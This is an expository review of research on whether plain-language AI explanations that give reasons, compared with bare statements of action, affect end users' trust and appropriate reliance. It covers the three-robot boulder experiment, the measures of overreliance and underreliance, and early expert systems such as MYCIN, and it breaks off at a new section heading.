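# AI explanations in plain language with and without a justification: what end users make of each, and which support appropriate reliance

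## The two forms of explanation, and what it means to rely on them well

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Its first programs date from the 1970s and 1980s. They were meant to put the goals and strategies of rule-based software into words, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). Many of the tools built since then serve engineers. An end user is someone who uses an AI system, or acts on its output, without having built it. End users could do little with a table of the system's internal numbers, and the explanations they get are mostly written in sentences.

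An action-only explanation states in plain language what a system does or recommends, without a reason. A justified explanation adds the reason. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people robots making identical moves and varied the text that went with them. The robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders to fetch food for stranded explorers. When a robot stopped, the action-only message was "I will stand still", while the justified message said that it couldn't get through and needed to wait for a break between the boulders. The action-only message makes the system's behaviour more visible, even if some readers would say it explains nothing. Ehsan and colleagues designed it as a neutral baseline, but people may read more into it than its designers put there.

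The reason links the stop to something outside the robot that the explorers can see for themselves. It also lets them predict what the robot will do next. If the robot is waiting for a gap, it should set off when one opens, and if it stays put in front of a wide gap, it has either misjudged the gap or stopped for another reason. "I will stand still" allows no prediction beyond the next moment. But the longer message contains more that can be false. If the robot had stopped because of a jammed wheel, the sentence about boulders would lead the explorers to look in the wrong place, although "I will stand still" would remain true.

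### What "justification" means

Writers on AI use the word "justification" for at least three different things. For Ehsan and colleagues it is the reason that an agent gives for its action, the "why" beside the "what". Nothing in this usage requires the reason to be the real cause. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to the subject, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, and such an account need not describe how the system reached the decision. (How far it does so is a matter of faithfulness, a separate problem.)

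The word can also mean evidence that an output is correct. For the robot, this might be a picture of the field with the speed and spacing of the boulders marked, from which an explorer could work out that no gap is wide enough. For a chatbot, it might be a worked solution or a passage from a source. This evidence can come from something other than the system that produced the output. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took exam answers from one language model, DeepSeek R1, and had another, DeepSeek V3, write arguments in their favour. Those arguments may well be relevant to whether an answer is right, but they can hardly count as R1's own reasons, because V3 wrote them.

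Lawyers use "justification" in another sense, to mean a defence of the decision as fair or lawful. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, discusses credit scoring, where a technical explanation might be that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That figure doesn't show whether the bank had any right to consider age, and Górski argues that the right to an explanation in EU law should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) similarly distinguishes an explanation, which gives the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which adds why the decision is "right" and "just". For the robot, the equivalent question is whether it should put its own safety ahead of the explorers' hunger, which experiments on how people read its messages cannot answer.

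The comparison between the two forms therefore depends on both stated reasons and evidence, and a sentence can be one without being the other. For example, "I need to wait for a break between the boulders" gives every reader a reason, but it is evidence only for readers who can see the boulders.

### The same comparison with a chatbot

A chatbot that answers a question takes no action apart from the answer, so the nearest counterpart of "I will stand still" is the answer alone. The nearest counterpart of the whole comparison is then between showing people only the system's answer and showing them the same answer with reasons. Palod and colleagues ran a version of this comparison. High-school graduates judged answers to very hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One group saw only the solution, and another also saw an argument that it was correct.

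The match is close but not exact. A robot acts whether or not a message appears, so an experimenter can compare showing "I will stand still" with showing no message, whereas removing the chatbot's answer leaves users with nothing to judge. The explorers also see the robot stop, so a statement without a justification is nearly redundant for them, while the chatbot's user learns the output only from the words.

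A chatbot's reasons, too, can teach the reader about the subject as well as justify the answer. A worked solution to a physics problem, for example, may include physics the reader didn't know. If people then judge the answer better, they may have learned from the physics without gaining any insight into the system. Results from answer-only conditions are relevant to the action-only form, but they are weaker evidence about it.

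### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of accepting or following the system's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. The explorers may distrust the robot and still rely on it because nobody else is bringing them food.

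Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust guides reliance, especially where a machine is too complicated for its user to understand completely. But trust only partly explains reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust questionnaire scores and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People also follow advice to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A study that finds only that people trust an AI system more when it gives reasons therefore doesn't show whether they would follow its advice more, or whether they should.

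Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong; Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right. Lee and See discuss much the same pair of failures under the names misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting the outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. In numbers:

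*overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs*

*underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs*

A user who accepts every correct AI answer and rejects every wrong one has zero overreliance and zero underreliance. A user who accepts everything has 100% overreliance and zero underreliance, and one who decides by tossing a coin can expect 50% on each.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten score the final decision against the truth, as the formulas above do, and ten others count only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI system's. There is a good argument for this narrower measure, because an explorer who already thought the robot should wait, and then agrees with it, has shown nothing about reliance. Unlike the formulas above, though, the narrower measure requires a record of what each user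 thought beforehand. Palod and colleagues, for instance, asked for one only from people who claimed to know the answer at once.

Palod and colleagues report a different measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that turn out to be wrong. The answer-only group did worse on it, at 47.3% against 43.9% for the group that saw an argument for the answer. But the study's other figures imply that people who saw the argument accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, roughly 58% against 53%. Both differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. Still, which group appears to do better depends on whether the percentage is taken out of accepted answers or out of wrong answers.

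All of these measures need an answer key, such as the one for an exam. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, because the output may be partly right or a matter of opinion. The formulas can't be applied to advice on a moral dilemma, for example, because the advice can't be counted as correct or incorrect.

### How better scores can hide worse detection

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A system gives 100 outputs, 70 right and 30 wrong. One group of users sees only the outputs, and another sees the outputs with reasons.

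| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 70 | 49 (70%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 30 (overreliance) | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
| Right outputs rejected, of 70 (underreliance) | 21 (30%) | 7 (10%) |
| Correct judgments, of 100 | 64 | 69 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 20 points | 10 points |

Trust and overall accuracy can both rise while users get worse at detecting errors. Here, correct judgments rise from 64 to 69, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see an improvement. Users also accept 87 outputs, up from 64, and a questionnaire might well show more trust. But they catch only 6 errors, down from 15. Overreliance rises from 50% to 80%, and the gap between how often users accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones halves.

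Accuracy improved because the system is right more often than it is wrong, so a general push towards accepting its outputs tends to gain more than it loses. Here, users accept fourteen more right outputs and nine more errors. Users who accepted everything would make 70 correct judgments, more than either group. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general rule that as acceptance approaches 100%, the joint accuracy of person and system converges on the system's own. The increase in acceptance also lowers the maximum number of correct judgments users could make. People who accept 64 outputs could make 94 correct judgments by accepting only right outputs and rejecting all 30 errors, while people who accept 87 can make 83 at most.

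That ceiling matters because a central promise of keeping a person in the loop is that the person will complement the machine, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They also complain that research often confuses how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes two failings. A person may follow the AI system too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it on the wrong occasions. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and they separately calculate the loss from choosing the wrong occasions.

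The objection has some force against the invented example. Both groups do worse than the system alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet the formula gives 80% overreliance for the group that saw reasons. If these users have no knowledge of their own to add, they will get the most judgments right by accepting everything, so the reasons helped them. The reasons mostly made users more willing to accept outputs and hardly changed how well they told right outputs from wrong ones. Without reasons, the odds of acceptance (acceptances per rejection) are 2.33 times as high for right outputs as for wrong ones, and with reasons they are 2.25 times as high.

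Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. The group given reasons accepted fourteen more right outputs for every nine more errors, so the group without reasons does better if accepting an error does more than about one and a half times the harm of rejecting a right output. For a robot among boulders, an error seems likely to do more harm than that. The trade could be better where people start out too suspicious. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low would reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance.

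A mild version of the invented pattern appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that users became better at spotting errors. The explanations' effect on whether users followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Users correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

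### Where the disagreement lies

People who favour giving reasons think they help users follow and anticipate what a system does, as when an explorer knows why a robot is waiting. Others want the system to state only its action, because a reason can persuade people to accept an output whether or not it is right. A third group would give only reasons that let users check the output. The main paper for this view, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), observes that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance.

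Much of this dispute can be tested. It depends on whether users respond to the content of a reason or merely to its presence, whether reasons help them catch errors, and whether the stated reason reports how the system decided. It might not, since the robot with the jammed wheel could display a sensible sentence about boulders.

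## The experiment that compared the two forms directly

The robots among the boulders come from an experiment that compared the two forms of explanation directly. Ehsan and colleagues posted a first version in 2021 and published the study in 2024 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They wanted to know whether people with and without a background in AI read the same explanation differently. Earlier data from two of them had hinted at a difference. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) reported that people who knew the technical side of computing differed from those who didn't, mainly on confidence and understandability. They suggested giving the same explanation to the engineers and passengers of self-driving cars and comparing their reactions.

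The three-robot experiment follows that plan, with students of AI instead of engineers and online workers instead of passengers. The online workers are the end users here, so their answers bear most directly on whether an AI system should give its users reasons.

### Same moves, different messages

Participants imagined that they were the stranded explorers, stuck inside a protective dome, with the boulders and a river of lava between them and the food. They could watch the robots on a video feed but couldn't steer them or call them back. Ehsan and colleagues left out controls on purpose, to make participants feel more dependent on the robots.

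Each participant watched six videos in random order, in which each of three robots succeeded and failed. The robots differed in colour and shape and had the neutral names Robot A, Robot B and Robot C. Their moves were identical, because all three replayed the same recorded sequence of actions. Only the text beside them differed:

- Robot A gave reasons. A language model trained to produce plausible reasons wrote them.
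- Robot B stated its action. Each move triggered a fixed phrase, so "I will move right" appeared as the robot moved right.
- Robot C showed a column of five numbers and no words.

The numbers were Q-values, which are learned estimates of how much future reward each action will bring in the current situation. The robot takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers show which action it will take but not why. In one scene where all three robots stood still, Robot C's highest value was 2.07, next to the numeral 4, so 4 presumably stood for standing still. Nobody told the participants what the 4 meant or that the numbers were Q-values.

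### The participants and the five rankings

The 96 students were taking an AI course, usually a third-year one, at a large public university in the United States. They had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method the robots' software had used to learn to cross the field. The 83 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Ehsan and colleagues admitted only workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI and had never taken an AI class. On a five-question test of programming and AI, the students averaged 4.73 points and the workers 0.91. Nobody in either group was over 25, and the groups had similar levels of education.

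After the videos, participants put the robots in order on five questions:

- **Understandability:** how understandable they found each robot's explanation of its actions.
- **Confidence:** how confident they were in each robot's ability to do its task.
- **Intelligence:** how intelligent each robot was.
- **Friendliness:** how friendly each robot was.
- **Second chance:** how willing they were to give each robot another chance after it had failed.

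Every question asked participants to judge by the explanations. They could not give tied ranks, and after each ranking they had to write down their reasons.

The same recorded decisions drove all three robots, so they were equally able. The correct answer to the confidence question was therefore a three-way tie, but the form did not allow ties. A high confidence rank measures how the message affected people's opinion of the robot, not whether that opinion was correct. The design isolates the effect of the wording very well, but it cannot show whether the wording helped anyone judge the robots more accurately.

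### How the robots ranked

With both groups and all five questions pooled, the reason-giving robot's odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the action-stating robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with numbers. The odds of ranking first, for example, are the number of times a robot came first for each time it didn't. The statistical model behind these ratios implies that the reason-giving robot took about 64% of the first places, the action-stating robot 25% and the robot with numbers 11%.

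The table compares reasons with bare action statements for each group. An odds ratio above 1 means the group tended to prefer reasons. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if people like those in the group had no preference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The workers have two p-values because Ehsan and colleagues analysed their rankings both with direct tests between pairs of robots and with a regression, which also produced the odds ratios.

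| Reasons against action only | Students: odds ratio | Students: p, pairwise test | Workers: odds ratio | Workers: p, regression | Workers: p, pairwise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3.96 | < .001 | 1.92 | .074 | .362 |
| Understandability | 13.7 | < .001 | 2.91 | .005 | .187 |
| Intelligence | 6.44 | < .001 | 2.36 | .018 | none given |
| Second chance | 4.34 | < .001 | 3.02 | .003 | .083 |
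| Friendliness | 345 | < .001 | 34.1 | < .001 | < .001 |
| All five pooled | 7.57 | | 3.26 | < .001 | |

The students preferred reasons on every question. For the workers, the pairwise tests detected a preference only on friendliness. On intelligence, Ehsan and colleagues give no pairwise figure for the workers but report that this group showed no preference among the three robots.

### Whether end users preferred reasons

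Ehsan and colleagues describe the workers' rankings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that the workers show no preference between the reason-giving and the action-stating robot on four of the five questions, but also that the reason-giving robot is "always the top choice across all dimensions" for both groups.

The two statements are compatible if the first describes what can be inferred about people like these workers and the second describes the rankings the workers themselves gave. Among the workers in the study, the reason-giving robot was ahead on every question, since all the odds ratios are above 1. Even on intelligence, where Ehsan and colleagues say that the robots received each rank about equally often, their model implies that the reason-giving robot took 47% of first places, against 27% for the action-stating robot. The pairwise tests showed that on four questions,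 leads of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal, however, because the study may have had too few people to detect a difference. On confidence, the workers' odds ratio was 1.92, with a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 3.9. The data are therefore compatible with end users having no preference, and almost as compatible with end users favouring reasons as strongly as the students did (3.96). Showing that the two forms inspire equal confidence would require a much narrower interval, with both ends close to 1.

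The regression gives stronger support for reasons than the pairwise tests do. Its p-values indicate that workers preferred reasons on four of the five questions, all except confidence. But those p-values are probably too small, because a worker who ranks one robot first can't also rank another first. The three ranks therefore depend on each other, and Ehsan and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. With three robots and no ties, adjusting for it would widen the margins of error by about a fifth, enough to raise the p-value for intelligence from .018 to just above .05. The pairwise tests account for the dependence, and they also set a stricter standard because they compare several pairs of robots at once.

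It is also unclear how many workers these figures come from. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) reported 53 workers in the first version, while the published paper reports 83. The published margins of error seem to fit the smaller number better. On confidence, intelligence and second chance, they are about a third wider for the workers than for the students, roughly as expected with 53 workers and 96 students. With 83 workers, they should be less than a tenth wider. If the analysis did leave out thirty people, including them might turn some of the near misses into detectable preferences or shrink the leads.

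Ehsan and colleagues' regression tests the difference between the groups directly. Students' preference for reasons over bare statements was significantly stronger than end users' on understandability, friendliness and intelligence, but not on confidence (p = .11) or second chance (p = .43). The table alone doesn't show that students care about reasons and end users don't, because a result can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups hardly differ.

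End users probably prefer explanations with reasons too, but by a smaller margin than students of AI do. The preference is clearest in how friendly the robot seems to them.

### The higher rank of bare statements among end users

The workers ranked the action-stating robot higher than the students did. The odds ratio was 1.99 across all five questions and at least 1.96 on each one. At first sight this suggests that people without technical training particularly like plain statements of action.

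The ranking form complicates that reading, because when one robot moves down, another has to move up. The two groups ranked the reason-giving robot much alike (odds ratio 0.86, p = .32), so most of the action-stating robot's gain among the workers was matched by a loss for the robot with numbers. The model implies that the workers put the numbers last about 69% of the time and the students about 51%. Someone who puts the numbers last because they find them unreadable raises "I will move right" by a place without necessarily liking it more. The ratio of 1.99 mixes a liking for action statements with a dislike of numbers, and the rankings alone can't separate the two.

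In their written answers, some workers valued action statements for a reason the designers hadn't intended. They compared the action-stating robot's messages with its movements and took comfort when the two agreed. One was reassured that the robot didn't claim to have gone right when it had gone down. Another gave it credit because it "at least said what its movements were going to be".

This is a reasonable thing for an explorer to want when they depend on a machine they can't control. If a robot says "I will move right" and then moves down, it has a fault, and anyone can spot it immediately without knowing about AI. A message with a justification allows the same check only if it also names the action. The sentence about waiting for a break between the boulders names it indirectly, since a reader has to work out that waiting means standing still.

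The comfort was worth less than it seemed in this experiment, though. Robot B's phrases were tied to its moves, so its words always matched its movement, in failed runs as well as successful ones. "I will move right" would be just as accurate if moving right took the robot into the lava. The match shows that the robot does what it announces, but not whether the action is a good one, which presumably matters more to an explorer waiting for food.

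Workers also took the brevity of the messages as a sign of competence. They described the language as brief, easy to understand and straight to the point. One liked that it stuck to "just the facts", and others saw the robot as business-like, getting on with the job without hesitation. But the same software chose the moves of all three robots, so the short phrases were not evidence that this robot was more competent. A designer who uses action-only messages to avoid persuading users may still end up with users who trust the system for its tone.

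Ehsan and colleagues found this appreciation most clearly when workers compared the action statements with the numbers on confidence and understandability. The comments therefore explain better why workers preferred "I will move right" to numbers than why some preferred it to a reason. The students were less impressed. One wrote that the action-stating robot "gave no explanation", and another saw no sign of decision-making in it, although all three robots made the same decisions.

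### What people liked about the reasons

Both groups praised the reason-giving robot, but much of the praise had little to do with its reasons. Participants valued hearing the "why", and they also liked the robot's personality and the varied style and length of its sentences. They found it funny when the robot said "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" as it crossed the field, although that line gives no reason for its actions.

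One worker compared the experience to talking a problem through with a friend. Another felt connected to the robot and wanted it to succeed. Participants credited the robot with emotional intelligence, but VentureBeat noted in its report on the paper's first version that they did so without evidence that the robot was making the right decisions. Ehsan and colleagues also listed among the first version's main findings that the two groups differed in what they counted as a humanlike explanation. The published abstract omits this finding, and the final discussion instead stresses that the groups were alike in liking the robot's language.

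The comments affect how to read the table. Friendliness is the only question on which the workers' preference for reasons was significant in every test, with an odds ratio of 34, and it is also the question that jokes and a chatty manner should affect most. On confidence, where reasons might be expected to matter more, the odds ratio was only 1.92 and wasn't significant in either analysis. The workers may have liked a companionable robot and cared little about being told why it moved. The reasons themselves may also have made the robot seem companionable, because explaining oneself is friendly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a robot that gave reasons in a flat tone or one that chatted without giving any.

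### Faith in numbers

The robot with numbers mostly came last, but the students found it more intelligent than the action-stating robot (p = .011), even though they found it less understandable (p = .002). Many took the numbers as a sign that the robot used an algorithm, although the other two robots also used one. Some students expected the numbers to help with finding faults, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant. A small minority worked out that each number belonged to an action and that the robot picked the action with the highest number. But even a student who fully understood the display would have learned only which action the robot rated best, not why.

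The workers ranked the action-stating robot above the one that gave numbers on every question except intelligence, where they had no detectable preference. They too had faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Some were drawn to the numbers because they were hard to understand, and one wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

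Ehsan and colleagues call this an explainability pitfall, a harmful effect of an explanation that nobody intended. The numbers were genuine, because the robot used them to choose its moves. Robot C therefore offered the most direct view of the decision process in the experiment, but it left most people with an impression and very little understanding. Ehsan and colleagues suggest two remedies, though they tested neither. One is to show users examples in which the numbers are faulty or meaningless. The other is to combine the formats, so that a user who reads a reason in words can expand it to see the Q-values.

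The result matters for the comparison between reasons and bare statements because it shows how loosely a good opinion of a system can be connected to understanding it. If people can rate a robot as intelligent on the strength of numbers they can't read, then a high rank for the reason-giving robot isn't proof that they took in its reasons. (Later experiments tested this with sentences that have the form of a reason and no content.)

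### Rankings and reliance

The study doesn't support VentureBeat's headline that experts are "too quick to rely" on explanations. Its participants were all students partway through a degree, and it didn't measure reliance. They gave their opinions after the robots had finished their runs and never had the chance to accept or reject anything, so overreliance and underreliance can't be calculated from the results. The closest question was whether they would give a robot a second chance, but they risked nothing by saying yes, because the robot and the hunger were imaginary.

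A modest change would have brought the experiment much closer to measuring reliance. The explorers could have had a button to halt the robot before each move, and some of the moves could have been mistakes. The researchers could then have counted how often people stopped bad moves and how often they stopped good ones, both when the robot gave reasons and when it didn't. Those counts can't be inferred from how people ranked three robots that behaved identically.

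Rankings also record the order in which workers placed the robots, but not how far apart they judged them to be. A worker who found the reasons slightly clearer than the bare statements would give the same ranking as one who found the bare statements hopeless, and both might trust all three robots or none of them. Everyone saw all three robots, so workers always judged the action-stating robot alongside one that said more. Users of a real system normally see one style of message, and someone who has only ever read "I will stand still" may not miss the reason, or may miss it badly after the first unexplained stop.

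The messages differed in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of giving a reason. Robot A's sentence at the boulders was several times as long as "I will stand still". Its messages also varied more from move to move, were more personal in tone, and were sometimes humorous. A cleaner comparison would use "I will stand still" against "I will stand still because no gap is wide enough", with the same vocabulary and tone. A third robot could add a cheerful remark, as long as the reason, that explains nothing. If the workers ranked the plain reason above the cheerful remark, the preference could be attributed to the reason.

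The comparison between the two groups is limited because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people a background in AI. They recruited students through a university course and workers through a marketplace for paid tasks, and matched them on age and education. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may still have differed in their familiarity with technology or in how much they used AI, so the differences in ranking may not come from AI training itself. This doesn't affect the comparison between reasons and bare statements within each group, since every participant judged both.

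Workers aged 25 or under with no knowledge of programming are also a narrow sample of end users. A nurse or a loan officer may also know nothing about AI, but can check a stated reason against the great deal they know about patients or loans. In the boulder field, participants could rely only on what they saw in the video.

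## The case for giving the reason

The explorers in the robot experiment couldn't overrule a robot, so a reason could change only their opinion of it. Much of the early case for giving reasons came from medicine, where a doctor can overrule a computer program's advice. A doctor who sees only the recommendation can follow it or ignore it, but if the program also shows its reason, she can object that the reason doesn't apply to this patient, correct a fact or rule that the program has wrong, or learn something she can use with the next patient.

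These programs were expert systems, which researchers and companies built from the 1970s to the 1990s. An expert system stored specialists' knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applied it to each case.

### Why MYCIN's builders added explanations

MYCIN was an expert system from Stanford University that advised physicians on treating infections. Its first explanations were for its programmers. Shortliffe, one of the builders, added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind the question on the screen. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recounts how the team realised that the same rule in English would show a physician, at least in part, why the question mattered, and so wrote a translator.

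Gorry had worked at MIT on a program that gave good advice about kidney failure, but in a 1973 essay he doubted that good advice was enough. He argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, they had to see the steps and facts behind its conclusions so that they could correct any that were wrong. MYCIN's builders thought the same was true for physicians who would only consult the program.

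By 1975, a physician could type WHY when a question appeared, and type it again to go one step further up the chain of reasoning. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a session about a patient called J. Smith, which includes a question about whether Smith's defences against infection are weakened. The reply to the first WHY shows that the answer will help establish whether his immune system is suppressed. The second reply shows that immune suppression is relevant to whether he has taken corticosteroids, and the third that steroids are relevant to which bacteria are causing his meningitis.

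One rule in that chain treats it as certain that a patient whose immune system isn't suppressed has had no corticosteroids. A physician who knew that Smith took a small dose of steroids and had a normal immune system would see that the rule was wrong for him. If the program had displayed only its final recommendation, she might have disagreed with it but couldn't have known which rule was wrong.

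The same group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable clinical adviser. Like the preference for the reason-giving robot, this shows what people want but not whether getting it would improve their decisions. The retrospective also gives an argument that doesn't depend on preference. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do to patients, so they must understand a recommendation well enough to justify following it, including to a patient who has been harmed.

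The builders list five purposes for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They closely link acceptance and persuasion to understanding, because people who understand how a program reaches its conclusions, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new cases. Much of the later criticism concerns the effects of explanations that persuade people without helping them understand the program.

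### What the early explanations left out

MYCIN could display its rules, but it had no record of why the rules were good ones. Clancey's clearest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. This reason appeared nowhere in the program, so users could not find it however many times they asked WHY.

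Users most need the reason for a rule when they should make an exception to it. Suppose a seven-year-old has a deadly infection and tetracycline is the only available drug that will treat it. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline for young children exists to prevent stained teeth will give the drug. If the rule existed because tetracycline stopped children's hearts, she would be right to refuse. The rule would be worded the same way in both cases, so a user who has only the rule can't tell whether to make an exception.

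Clancey found that physicians, too, very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been reasoning that way. This partly undercuts the demand for justification, because people can practise medicine well using rules whose reasons they have forgotten. But a physician can look up the reasons, whereas MYCIN could not provide them to its users.

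*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When asked how it allowed for high calcium in the blood, the program could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75, but not that high calcium, combined with digitalis, makes it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker. Its programmers had used that knowledge when writing the code, which did not contain it and could run without it.

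In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use a program that recommended doses of digitalis and ask questions aloud. One wanted to know why it was recommending a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout had to answer himself, explaining that the patient was going to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. To address this, he built XPLAIN, which wrote the advisory program from medical facts and principles and kept a record of how it had done so, from which it drew the justifications. He also hoped that explanations would help users notice when they were using a program beyond its expertise, which a dose alone would not show.

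### Trace, justification and strategy

By the 1990s researchers had names for these differences. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) set out the usual three kinds. A trace gives the information and steps that led to the result. A justification gives the theory or causal knowledge that makes the result reasonable. A strategic explanation describes the system's overall plan for tackling the problem. The system generates traces as it works, so they are the easiest to produce and were the most common.

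MYCIN's WHY command produced traces. The fact about bones and teeth is a justification. A strategic explanation would show a physician why the program considers meningitis before it considers whether the infection is bacterial. MYCIN could provide little explanation of this kind because it tried the rules relevant to a question in the order they were entered, so there was often no plan to describe.

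Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the three kinds using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, a conclusion needs both facts and a warrant, which is a statement of why those facts justify the conclusion. The warrant in turn needs backing. *The Toulmin pattern*, from the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes backing as the assurances without which a warrant would have no authority.

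In an invented example from auditing, a company sets money aside to cover bills that some customers will never pay, and an auditor has to judge whether the sum is large enough.

| Part of the argument | In the auditing case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company has set aside too little for unpaid bills. |
| Data | Bills more than 90 days overdue make up 20% of what customers owe, up from 10% last year, but the sum set aside hasn't changed. |
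| Warrant | The longer a bill goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is to pay it. |
| Backing | Over five years the company collected 95% of its recent bills, but only 60% of those more than 90 days overdue. |

A trace for this case would show that the system compared the two years, found that the share of overdue bills had doubled, and applied its rule for old debts. This is mostly data, to which a justification would add the warrant and backing. A strategic explanation might be that the system checks figures based on managers' estimates first because they are the easiest to get wrong. That helps an auditor plan her work but does little to support this claim.

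Each part gives the auditor something different to dispute. She can find out from the trace that the system misread last year's figure, and she can see from the warrant that something she knows about the customers matters. If the late bills all belong to a government department that pays slowly but always pays, for example, the general rule about old debts doesn't hold. Toulmin called circumstances like these, in which the warrant has to be set aside, the rebuttal. An auditor who saw only the claim might know about the department but never think to mention it.

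### The experiments with auditors and students

Ye and Johnson gave twenty practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, along with the three kinds of explanation, and measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes most.

The result fits the argument from Toulmin. Practising auditors presumably know how to read a set of figures but not the system's grounds for drawing a conclusion from them, which a justification provides. The sample of twenty was small, but the participants were professionals working on tasks from their own field, unlike those in many later studies of explanations.

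Ye and Johnson expected the findings to apply to other fields where decisions rest on judgment, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. Much of what people now ask AI systems about fits this description. Greater acceptance is also hardest to interpret in these fields, because there is no ready set of correct answers to check against.

A year earlier, Everett's doctoral thesis, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* (1994), reported a larger experiment. 260 students matched products to manufacturing processes with a simulated expert system, and Everett varied whether its explanations contained facts, a trace or a justification. Facts helped with clarification, and traces helped with "duplication", which presumably means being able to repeat the system's reasoning. Justifications led to "ratification", or endorsement of the advice.

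Whether the system gave justifications strongly affected most of the students' opinions of it, and Everett concluded that acceptance of an expert system may depend on justifications. Students even rated the system easier to use when it gave them, though they had no bearing on ease of use. This is encouraging for a developer who wants people to use the system, but it is weaker evidence that the students were weighing the justifications, because a better opinion of everything about a system looks more like general goodwill than a response to particular reasons.

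Gregor and Benbasat reviewed this research at the end of the decade in *Explanations from intelligent systems*. They concluded that explanations matter to users in three circumstances: when something about the output looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Well-designed explanations had improved users' performance, learning and opinion of the system. Gregor and Benbasat also expected explanations with adequate justification, in Toulmin's sense, to be more persuasive and to lead to more trust and agreement.

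They added that people won't use an explanation if getting it takes too much effort, so a system should show explanations automatically where it can do so unobtrusively, and fit them to the case at hand. Everett had found that even a single keystroke could affect whether a student looked at an explanation. A WHY command therefore serves users who are already suspicious, because those who see nothing wrong with the advice have little reason to type the command, even though they most need to find an error.

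The experiments tested only part of the case for reasons. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) note in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that earlier research was limited by its use of simulated systems, and both of these experiments used them. Gorry wanted experts to find the faulty step and repair it, which is different from the auditors agreeing more after reading a justification and much harder to measure.

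### Plates of food and a fallible adviser

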